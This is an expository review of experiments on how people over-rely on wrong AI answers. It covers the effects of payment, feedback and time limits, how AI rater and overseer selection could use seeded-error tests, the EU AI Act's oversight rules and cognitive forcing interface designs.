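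Besides raising average accuracy, an overseer is there to catch the few dangerous errors that a usually correct model may still make. Expertise can help with this if it lets someone test a claim independently, by running the code, redoing a calculation or checking whether a cited passage supports the exact statement. An expert's general impression that an answer looks wrong becomes less useful as models improve, because the model will more often be right when the two disagree.

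## Do traits matter more than working conditions?

Working conditions seem to matter at least as much as traits. Feedback, payment and the mere presence of an AI answer all changed people's behavior, in some experiments far more than any measured trait did. It is less certain whether the same people accept wrong answers from one task to the next.

### Payment, feedback and time limits

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. The others got neither. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the combination raised the share who overrode its answer from 20.0% to 42.3%.

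The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. In both experiments, everyone also solved one problem without the chatbot, which shows how well they did alone.

| Condition | Correct advice followed | Faulty advice followed | Discernment (d') | Caution (c) | Right without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 | 42.4% |
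| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 | 64.2% |
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 | 46.9% |
| 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 | 32.6% |

Payment and feedback greatly improved discernment but made people only slightly more cautious. They also made people much better at solving the problems alone, so participants may have overridden the chatbot more often because they had worked out the answer themselves.

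Accuracy across all the problems supports this reading. Without payment and feedback, a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy from 42.4% to 30.7%, about 12 percentage points. With them, it lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 45.5%, about 19 points. The difference between the two losses could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from a faulty chatbot. They raised accuracy about as much for people with no chatbot as for people with a faulty one.

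The time limit made people less accurate but no more likely to follow faulty advice. They followed correct advice less often, perhaps partly because some ran out of time, though the limit's effects on following correct and faulty advice did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). The limit mainly made people who rejected faulty advice less likely to find the right answer. Among people who consulted a faulty chatbot, it cut the share who rejected the answer and solved the problem by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, and raised the share who rejected the answer but still got the problem wrong by about 8 points, to 13.8%. A hurried overseer may therefore still doubt the AI but not have time to work out the right answer.

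Correct answers from the chatbot more than made up for the lack of time. Under the 30-second limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of problems right when it was correct, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with no time limit.

### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment cannot show whether the payment or the feedback helped. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment on its own. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to an AI, which was usually wrong.

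In the first experiment, participants with AI access could query a live model, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The second experiment used recorded answers instead. For example, the AI might answer that the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* was bright yellow with black trim, when it is white and red. In this experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people with access to it.

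In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
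| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (automatic advice), no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (automatic advice), money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Under this payment rule, answering pays on average only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth experiment, people with money at stake and access to the AI got 16% of questions right and declined to answer 8%, so they got about 76% wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about half a cent.

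Money offset little of the drop in "I don't know" answers caused by AI access. In the third experiment, it had no significant effect on how often participants gave that answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that participants had forgotten the payment rule, which appeared only at the start, and that rating their confidence after each question had encouraged them to guess. The fourth experiment repeated the rule with every question and dropped the ratings. Money then raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 6 percentage points among people with AI and 9 among people without it, whereas AI access lowered that share by about 30.

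Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining. None of the three experiments showed this, so money and AI seem to have affected declining largely separately.

Money made people rely on the AI less. In the fourth experiment, they asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more questions right. In the fifth, they could not avoid seeing the advice, but money still doubled their share of right answers, from 7% to 14%, so they must have rejected more of it.

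Without money at stake, people with AI got between 7% and 11% right, about as well as if they had copied every suggestion. Copying would have scored up to 11%, because two of the 18 recorded AI answers (a green turtle and white team shirts) roughly matched answers the researchers accepted as correct. People without AI got about 27% right, so some of those who deferred to the AI must have given up answers they could have reached themselves.

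These results come from one narrow kind of question and an AI chosen because it failed on such questions. Newer commercial models answered most of the six questions correctly, so participants accustomed to those models had some reason to trust the advice. It is unknown whether people would stop declining to the same extent with an AI that was usually right, but if they did, it would do less harm.

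The experiments did not measure traits, but their results suggest a limit on how much traits can matter. When people with AI decline only 1% to 3% of questions, there is little difference between individuals for a trait to explain.

### What feedback teaches

Jones and colleagues tested feedback without payment. In their third experiment, an assistant advised students on four questions and was either always right or always wrong. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the correct answer the student was surest of. The table shows overreliance rates for the students who had conversations with the assistant.

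| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38% | 48% | 43% |
| Feedback | 67% | 21% | 44% |

Without feedback, whether the assistant's earlier answers had been right made no significant difference to how easily its false fifth answer misled students. With feedback, students became much harder to mislead if the earlier answers had been wrong, but much easier to mislead if they had been right. Students learned from the feedback how far to trust the assistant, but on average they got no better at noticing that the fifth answer was false.

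This matters for overseers because most AI systems worth using are usually right. An overseer who keeps hearing that the AI was correct may come to trust it more. That extra trust is reasonable and will usually improve their decisions, but it also makes them more likely to accept the rare errors they are there to catch.

Students who got no feedback could sometimes detect falsehoods. During the first four conversations, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But resisting its false arguments did not make them trust it less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

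Feedback on a bad assistant made about as much difference to people who were unsure of the answer as to people who were surer, but the unsure people remained much easier to persuade. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students had little confidence in their last answer, an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 61% of them despite the feedback. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, an equally bad assistant persuaded 89%.

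### How sure people are of their answer

The same person is sure of some answers and unsure of others, so confidence in a particular answer is neither a trait nor a working condition. This confidence strongly affects whether a true argument is more persuasive than a false one. Jones and colleagues analyzed 677 conversations in which a participant disagreed with an AI whose earlier record did not indicate whether it was now right. The table shows the persuasion rates that their statistical model predicts.

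| Confidence in first answer | Persuaded when the AI was right | Persuaded when the AI was wrong | Advantage of truth | Discernment (d') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point | 0.04 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points | 0.49 |

People who were half sure of their answer switched to a wrong one almost as readily as to the right one. Highly confident people switched more readily to the right answer than to a wrong one, mostly because those who were already right kept their answer. Those who were confident but wrong were still fairly easy to correct.

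Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers. In everyday life, people mostly ask an AI about things they are unsure of, where correct answers have the smallest advantage over wrong ones.

Truth's advantage also seems to depend on the AI making an argument. In the third experiment, among students who got no feedback and saw only one-line hints, true hints persuaded 25% and false ones 32%. A conversation may expose weak reasoning that students would miss if they saw only the answer. But an AI may also argue better for the answer it would have given anyway. On these questions that was usually the true answer, so truth might have no advantage when the AI's own answer is wrong.

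### Comparing a trait with a treatment

Shaw and Nave's pooled data let us compare traits and working conditions on the same outcomes. The first column shows how each trait or condition changed the gap in accuracy between correct and faulty advice, as a multiplier on the odds ratio. The second shows how it changed the odds of following a faulty chatbot rather than rejecting its answer and solving the problem. In both columns, a number below 1 means less dependence on the chatbot.

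| Condition or trait | Gap between correct and faulty advice | Following a faulty chatbot rather than correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and feedback | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 30-second limit | 0.92 | 3.19 |
| Fluid intelligence, one standard deviation higher | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Need for cognition, one standard deviation higher | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Trust in AI, one standard deviation higher | 2.81 | 4.36 |

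Payment and feedback appear to have about the same effect as one standard deviation of intelligence, but the match depends partly on using that conventional unit. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the top half is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average person in the bottom half. Comparing the two halves changes the odds ratio for intelligence from 0.37 to about 0.20 (0.37 to the power of 1.6), which makes its effect look stronger than that of payment and feedback.

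The size of a treatment is just as arbitrary. Shaw and Nave chose 20 cents and 30 seconds, and $20 or 10 seconds might have had a much larger effect. The estimates for the two treatments are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for payment and feedback in the last column runs from 0.15 to 0.93, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing.

How much a trait explains also depends on how much the people in a study differ in it. If an employer's overseers are all graduates who passed a reasoning test, they differ less in intelligence than the general public does, so intelligence will explain less of the difference in their work. Changing their working conditions could still affect all of them.

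Treatments also provide stronger evidence about causes than traits do, because researchers assign them at random. The people who got payment and feedback did not differ systematically from those who didn't, so the payment and feedback probably caused the difference in their results. People with high trust in AI may differ from others in many ways, and Shaw and Nave measured their trust after the task.

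Finally, questionnaires measure traits with some error, which makes a trait's effect look smaller than it is. Treatments don't have this problem, because researchers know exactly who got them. Dividing a trait's effect per standard deviation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability corrects for the measurement error. Jones and colleagues found that one standard deviation of need for cognition reduced persuasion by 3.9 percentage points. If their three-statement scale had a reliability of 0.6, the corrected effect would be about 5 points (3.9 / √0.6), or about 8 points between the average person in the top half and the average person in the bottom half.

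That is still much less than the effect of feedback in the same project, which cut overreliance by 27 points after four wrong answers. Having a conversation instead of reading a one-line hint raised persuasion by 25 points. Working conditions clearly mattered more than need for cognition, but it is unclear from the evidence whether they mattered more than intelligence or trust.

Shaw and Nave found no sign that traits and conditions interact, for example that intelligence matters only when people have time to use it. The 30-second limit did not significantly change how well trust, intelligence or need for cognition predicted who followed the chatbot.

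### Would the same people be misled again?

Someone who follows wrong advice in one experiment may be gullible or may just be having a bad day. To tell which, researchers would have to test the same people on different tasks, weeks apart, and see whether those who followed more wrong advice than others the first time did so again.

Swaroop and colleagues provide evidence over a much shorter period. They used the first ten minutes of a logic puzzle session to divide people into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half. In the next ten minutes, some participants from each half saw the AI's advice before answering every question. Of these, the more overreliant people spent about 26 seconds on each question and were slightly less accurate than the AI, while the others spent about 46 seconds and were more accurate than the AI. People's way of working therefore seems to have persisted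 for at least 20 minutes.

The more overreliant half of participants had slightly lower need for cognition (p = 0.038), which fits overreliance being a lasting trait. But they also reported making less effort, which could reflect their mood or their interest in that task. Swaroop and colleagues recommend measuring overreliance again whenever someone starts a new task. Each person in their experiments did only one task in one session, so they did not test whether overreliance varies between tasks or days.

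Even a longer study could give a misleading answer, because effects that appear reliably in groups are often poor measures of how individuals differ. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this problem in *The reliability paradox*. *Reliability and statistical power* illustrates it with the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a word's ink. People are slower to name blue ink when the word is "red" than when it is "blue", and even a small study will show this. But the people slowed the most the first time they take the test are often not the ones slowed the most the second time.

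The two facts are connected. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that an experiment produces a dependable average effect when people respond alike, which leaves little difference between them to measure. Experiments on wrong AI advice may have the same problem. Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, so their task demonstrates the effect well but is probably poor at measuring how individuals differ.

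Subtracting one score from another can lower reliability further, because the result contains the noise of both. *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* notes that researchers often blame low reliability on such difference scores. A natural measure of dependence on a chatbot is also a difference score, since it subtracts a person's accuracy with faulty advice from their accuracy with correct advice.

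A simple model shows how much noise to expect. Let m be the average chance that people follow a wrong answer, v the variance of that chance between people (the square of its standard deviation), and k the number of wrong answers each person sees. If each decision is independent, then:

reliability = v / (v + [m(1 − m) − v] / k)

The part after the plus sign is the noise from observing only k decisions, and it shrinks as k grows. Noise in both tests weakens the correlation between them:

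measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

Suppose people follow wrong answers 70% of the time on average, and the true correlation between their susceptibility on two tasks is 0.6, which would make susceptibility a fairly stable trait. The table shows the correlation researchers could expect to measure, depending on how much people really differ in susceptibility.

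| Wrong answers seen in each test | Reliability if the standard deviation is 20 points | Measured correlation | Reliability if it is 10 points | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

If people took two tests as short as Shaw and Nave's weeks apart, each with only three or four wrong AI answers, their scores might correlate at about 0.08 even if susceptibility were fairly stable. According to *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, such noise also affects comparisons between groups, so a weak measure could understate how much experts and novices differ.

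Longer tests reduce this noise, but they do not remove the effect of how someone is doing that day. Someone who is tired throughout a long session will get a consistent score that may not describe them well a week later. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports on more than 250 people who did a series of cognitive tasks over several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, but the researchers concluded that measuring something as stable as a trait may take more than one session.

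## How should overseers be chosen and tested?

The best way to choose overseers is probably to test them on samples of the work that include known errors, and to score how they treat both correct and wrong answers. Choosing people by a trait such as need for cognition would probably reduce overreliance by only a few percentage points. AI developers say little about how they choose the people who rate their models' answers. European law will soon require competent overseers for some AI systems, but it does not specify a test.

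### How developers and contractors choose raters

One of the best-documented cases is still OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, an early use of human feedback to make a language model follow instructions. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI looked for people who flagged sensitive content and ranked answers much as its own researchers did. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) adds that OpenAI generally turned away applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

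Agreement with the researchers is a reasonable test of whether an applicant will apply a company's rules on offensive content, because the company decides what those rules are. It is a worse test of whether an applicant will catch convincing errors, because the researchers may miss some too. If the researchers wrongly approve 10 of 100 test answers, an applicant who judges every answer correctly will agree with them on only 90, while one who makes exactly the same mistakes will agree on all 100.

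Chalkidis reports that in 2022 Anthropic mainly hired American workers with a "master" qualification on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, favored the most prolific, and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality. According to Anthropic's later documents, outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Chalkidis surveyed the public documents of five developers and found that the developers usually describe the rating task but give few details about how they select and train raters.

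Some other projects are more open. *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, gave applicants sample rating tasks and kept only those who agreed with expert labels often enough. Projects that need specialists rely more on professional experience. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, required experts to have at least four years' experience, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI video production, accepted 20 of about 50 candidates after a portfolio review, an interview and a calibration exercise. *Xpertbench* (2026), another benchmark of expert tasks, had senior annotators review trial work and dropped experts whose work was inconsistent in quality.

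Trial work is the most useful of these checks for choosing overseers. A long career suggests that someone knows the subject, but experienced doctors and programmers still accept many wrong AI answers in their own fields.

Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research, comes closest to testing for error detection. *How Prolific is building an AI research community* (Laeber, 2025) describes a general exam in verbal comprehension, pattern recognition and problem solving, which resembles an intelligence test. Those who pass take a second test, in which they compare AI answers, find factual errors and write structured text. According to Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks*, the fact-checking part measures how accurately people detect and locate errors in long texts, and they must support their corrections with references. This requirement makes it harder to score well by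 flagging everything.

Prolific invites people to take the test partly because of their high approval rates in earlier studies, according to its *AI taskers*. A high approval rate shows that researchers accepted someone's past work, which is better evidence of diligence than of skill at spotting errors. Prolific also sells access to the people who pass, and its descriptions include no evidence that they catch more errors afterwards.

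### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems in use, but not for contractors who rate a chatbot's answers during training. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers of these systems to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on AI. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

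Organizations that use AI systems choose who oversees them. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires these organizations to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the support they need. It names no test, qualification or trait, so the organizations have to decide what makes someone competent.

Neither article applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

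The same regulation weakened a separate duty on staff training, so employers must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. More detailed guidance is also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk AI had appeared by then, a standard on quality management.

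The awareness requirement is unlikely to achieve much by itself. In research on the illusory truth effect, general warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Employers that want their overseers to catch errors will have to go beyond the wording of the law and measure whether they do.

### What choosing by trait could gain

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI persuaded 3.9 percentage points fewer students for each standard deviation of need for cognition. An employer that hired only high scorers could expect to gain:

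gain = effect per standard deviation × average score of those hired

The average score of the people hired is measured in standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, this average equals the height of the standard curve at the cut-off divided by the share of applicants hired. Hiring the top quarter, for example, puts the cut-off at 0.674, where the curve's height is 0.318. The people hired therefore average 0.318 / 0.25, or 1.27, standard deviations above the mean, and the gain is 1.27 × 3.9, or about 5 points.

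The last column of the table applies the same method to fluid intelligence. It uses the pooled result from Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, in which each standard deviation of higher fluid intelligence multiplied by 0.37 the odds that a person followed a faulty chatbot rather than correcting it.

| Applicants hired | Average score of those hired | Reduction in persuasion if chosen by need for cognition | Chance of following a faulty chatbot if chosen by fluid intelligence |
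|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| Top half | 0.80 | 3 points | 63% |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 5 points | 51% |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 7 points | 39% |

Selecting overseers for high need for cognition brings only a small gain for the effort involved. To fill 20 posts from the top tenth of scorers, an employer would have to find and test 200 people. If the AI persuaded 60% or 70% of people in general, it would still persuade most of those hired.

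Even these estimated gains are probably too high. The calculation assumes that the effect is the same size at every level of the trait and that it carries over from undergraduates to working overseers. Need for cognition also had the strongest result of the ten scales Jones and colleagues tested, and the strongest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. If an employer's applicants vary only half as much in need for cognition as the students did, the gain halves.

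Applicants, unlike the students, also have a reason to exaggerate how much they enjoy thinking, and they will easily guess which responses an employer hopes to see. A high score on a timed intelligence test is harder to fake.

A more basic problem is that hiring people with a high need for cognition may only select for caution. If these people are more resistant to all answers, true or false, hiring the top quarter would lower discernment (d') from 0.32 to about 0.29. If they are more resistant only to false answers, discernment would rise to about 0.60.

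The figures for fluid intelligence look much better, but some of that gain comes from people solving the problems themselves, so it may shrink or disappear on problems the overseer can't solve.

### Testing people on the work itself

A seeded-error test measures an applicant's behavior directly instead of inferring it from a trait. The employer collects answers of the kind the overseer will see, some correct and some with known errors, and asks the applicant to approve or reject each one. The employer then calculates the applicant's discernment and caution from the share of correct answers approved (H) and the share of wrong ones approved (F). The test must include both kinds of answer, because someone who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

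The main difficulty is that short tests are imprecise. If an applicant sees n seeded errors, the standard error of F, which is the typical distance between the measured share and the applicant's true one, is:

standard error = √(F(1 − F) / n)

For someone who misses half of all errors, the measured share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points on a test with 20 seeded errors and 5 points on a test with 100. Comparing two applicants is harder because both scores are noisy. If each misses about half of the errors, their measured shares must differ by about 31 points on the 20-error test, or 14 points on the 100-error test, before the employer can be reasonably confident, at the usual 95% level, that one is better.

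Discernment (d') is calculated from the share of correct answers an applicant approves and the share of wrong ones, so measuring it precisely takes many answers of both kinds. An applicant who truly approves 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d' of 1.28. The standard error of d' is about 0.47 with 20 answers of each kind and about 0.21 with 100 of each. At three minutes per answer, the 200-answer test would take ten hours, so an employer might have to spread it over a paid trial period.

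Real qualification tests are often much shorter. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) gave people who applied to compare AI answers a test of ten questions and accepted those who scored more than 80%, which means at least nine right. Someone who would get 70% of such questions right in the long run has a 15% chance of passing, and someone who would get 90% right has a 26% chance of failing. The test was meant to find people who understood the instructions, and it may have done this well enough, but ten questions are too few to measure how well someone catches errors.

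A noisy test can still improve a group of hires, even when it is unfair to some individuals. Suppose people accept 70% of wrong answers on average and an employer hires the quarter of applicants who accepted the fewest in the test. The expected reduction is:

reduction = 1.27 × s × √reliability × r

Here, s is the standard deviation of people's true acceptance rates, and r is the correlation between those rates in the test and at work. The reliability depends on s and the number of seeded errors, according to the formula used earlier to measure susceptibility.

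| True differences between people (s) | Seeded errors | Reduction if r is 1 | Reduction if r is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 | 23 points | 14 points |
| 20 points | 100 | 25 points | 15 points |
| 10 points | 20 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 points | 100 | 12 points | 7 points |

The true values of s and r are unknown. But even if people differ only slightly and the test matches the job imperfectly, a 20-error test does about as well as selecting for need for cognition does under the optimistic estimate, and it could do several times better. The test also shows whether the people hired are more discerning or only more suspicious, as long as the employer also scores their responses to correct answers and ranks applicants by discernment.

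Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence that choosing people by results works. From 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of world events for a contest organized by an American intelligence research agency. Each year they moved the most accurate 2% into elite teams. These "superforecasters" mostly stayed well ahead of other volunteers in later years. Luck in the first year can explain little of their lead, though some of it came from working with other strong forecasters.

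The forecasters answered many questions, and events eventually settled each one. The scoring penalized both overestimates and underestimates, so nobody could win by being cautious about everything. An overseer's decisions often have no such outcome to check them against, but seeded errors can supply one.

### How seeded-error tests fail

The most serious risk is that seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. Suppose an AI gives 50 wrong answers, and its overseer catches 80% of seeded errors but only 40% of real ones. The employer would expect 10 wrong answers to get through, but 30 would. An employer can only seed errors that someone has already found, and those are likely to be easier to spot than errors everyone has missed. The best errors to seed are probably real AI mistakes that got past at least one reviewer before someone found them.

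Catching different kinds of errors can also take different skills. Liu and colleagues planted several kinds in their chatbot's replies. One reply called matches crucial for survival on the moon "due to limited oxygen availability", which a reader can reject by remembering that matches need oxygen to burn. Another summarized an article and said that sneezing flushes out cells, when the original said particulates. A reader could catch this only by comparing the summary with the article. An overseer who did well on the first kind of error might miss most of the second, so the test should contain each kind in roughly the proportion that occurs at work.

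Applicants may behave differently in a test than at work. Half of the answers in a test might be wrong, compared with one in fifty at work, and people who expect many errors will probably look harder and reject more. Applicants may also ask a chatbot for help, in which case the test measures the chatbot's ability instead of theirs. The contractors who supplied raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgments for training AI, took measures to stop the raters from using language models.

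*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that quality checks are difficult when raters choose which of two answers they prefer, because people reasonably differ and no correct label exists. An employer can still add clear factual errors to such work and test whether raters catch them, but a good score is weak evidence of a rater's judgment in matters of taste.

These problems are easier to manage if testing continues after hiring. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies the use of questions with known answers, called golden questions, to monitor raters and motivate them to work carefully. If an overseer judges 100 answers a day and 2 of them are errors planted by the employer, the employer will have 100 results after 50 working days. Because the overseer meets these errors during ordinary work, including when tired or hurried, the score should reflect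 the job better than an entrance test does. Someone must remove the planted errors afterwards so that nobody acts on one the overseer approved.

### Watching how overseers work

Overseers' behavior on screen may also reveal overreliance. Liu and colleagues divided the recordings of their 77 participants, mostly young people from two universities, into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds. They used software to group similar segments, compared the groups with how much misinformation had influenced each person's finished work, and described five patterns.

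| Behavior | More overreliance | Less overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, when planning a trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by editing |
| Starting a task | No distinctive pattern | Reading the task closely before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot, when ranking survival items | Returning to its answer for each item | Reading its answer, then finishing the ranking alone |
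| Editing a summary | Moving roughly around the page and pasting long passages at the end | Making small changes at specific points |
| Hesitating, when ranking survival items | Pausing for a long time, then asking the chatbot and accepting its answer | No distinctive pattern |

The early reading pattern appeared in two of the three tasks and never in a group with high overreliance. One person who relied little on the chatbot described having "a rough outline in my mind" before using it. Forming a view first gives people something to compare the AI's answer with. But careful people may both read first and check the AI's answer, in which case making everyone read first would help less.

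People who doubt an AI's answer may still accept it. Some people showed a hesitation pattern, in which they paused, asked follow-up questions and then adopted the misinformation anyway. An employer that counted questions to the AI as a sign of careful checking would have rated these people well. Only nine people were in this group, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

The other patterns are also too uncertain for judging individuals. The software found 154 groups of segments, of which 54 passed the researchers' checks and only 18 had clearly high or low overreliance. Every segment received the person's score for the whole task, so the analysis cannot show that a particular action led to a particular mistake. Most patterns appeared in only one task, and an overseer who just approves or rejects answers may never copy and paste.

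Employers would need to find the equivalent signs for their own work, such as approving a long answer within seconds or never opening the cited source. But a fast worker may be an expert who spots errors quickly, and anyone who knows about the monitoring can scroll slowly without reading. An unusual pattern is a good reason to test someone with more seeded errors, which can show whether they miss them.

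### Can training help?

There is little evidence that training makes people better at catching false AI answers. The clearest warning comes from the trial in Pakistan, where wrong suggestions misled doctors even after a 20-hour course on AI. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Training did improve forecasting in the Good Judgment Project, where less than an hour of instruction in probability and common biases made volunteers' forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of people without it. That is a good gain for so little training, but the forecasters had time to research their questions and revise their answers, and no AI was trying to persuade them.

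Practice on deliberately planted errors seems a promising form of training because people can learn the right answer immediately. But in experiments by Jones and colleagues, students mainly learned from feedback how far to trust a particular assistant. Trainees who are told only that an answer was wrong might likewise learn to be more suspicious. A better exercise would show them where the error was and how they could have found it, then test them on new errors mixed with correct answers. It is unclear whether this would improve discernment for long.

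Existing training often has a different purpose. *AgenticVBench* used its calibration exercise to get experts to apply terms the same way and to assign them roles. Shared usage makes their scores more consistent, but they can still all approve the same false answer.

### Fairness and variety

Any selection test can exclude some groups more than others. Suppose two groups of applicants have equally varied scores on a reasoning exam, but their averages differ by half a standard deviation. If 25% of the higher-scoring group reaches the pass mark, only 12% of the other group will. If the pass mark is raised so that 10% of the first group reaches it, fewer than 4% of the second will. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. In both examples, the lower-scoring group's rate is less than half of the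 other group's.

The harm is greatest when the exam measures something the job doesn't need. A timed test in English may reject a careful reader who works slowly in a second language. This would matter, since over half of the InstructGPT raters lived in Southeast Asia. A seeded-error test is easier to justify because it consists of the work itself, but it can also be unfair if its time limit is tighter than the job requires or its topics favor one country. Employers can check the reasoning exam after hiring. If people who barely passed catch as many errors as those who did very well, the exam is excluding people for little benefit.

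Selection can also make a workforce too uniform. About three-quarters of the InstructGPT raters were under 35, and about 90% had a university degree. Choosing people who agree with the company's researchers narrows the range further. Overseers who think alike are likely to miss the same errors, which removes much of the benefit of having several. A uniform workforce also hides disagreements about taste or values that the developer may need to know about.

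A seeded-error test has less of this effect, because people can find a factual error in different ways and need not share the employer's opinions. An employer can also use the test to set a minimum standard, then choose a varied group from those who pass. Applicants whose scores differ by one or two on a 20-error test are practically tied, so choosing the one whose training or experience differs most from the rest of the team reduces accuracy very little.

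## Which interface designs help, and do they help the people most at risk?

Several designs make people follow fewer wrong AI answers, but they seldom raise overall accuracy, because people often reject more correct answers too. Designs that push people to think may also help people who dislike thinking the least. Hiding an AI's advice when it was uncertain most clearly helped people who relied on it too much, but in the experiment that tested this, the AI was uncertain exactly when it was wrong.

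### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing design interrupts people so that they think about a question before accepting an answer. Medicine already used interruptions such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs on people working with an AI.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well people picked the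 ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, and none of the three was significantly better than the others. But when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the averages imply that forcing also lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

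### How a design can widen the gap between overseers

Buçinca and colleagues also split their participants into halves with lower and higher need for cognition.

| | Lower half, shown at once | Lower half, forcing | Higher half, shown at once | Higher half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 50% | 37% | 77% | 57% |
| Right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion | 9% | 26% | 8% | 29% |
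| Right ingredient and best replacement despite a wrong suggestion | 3% | 6% | 2% | 11% |

A low overreliance rate can be a sign of carelessness. With ordinary designs, people who disliked effortful thought followed the AI's wrong suggestion less often than people who enjoyed it, but they were no better at catching the error. They chose some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for people who enjoyed effortful thought.

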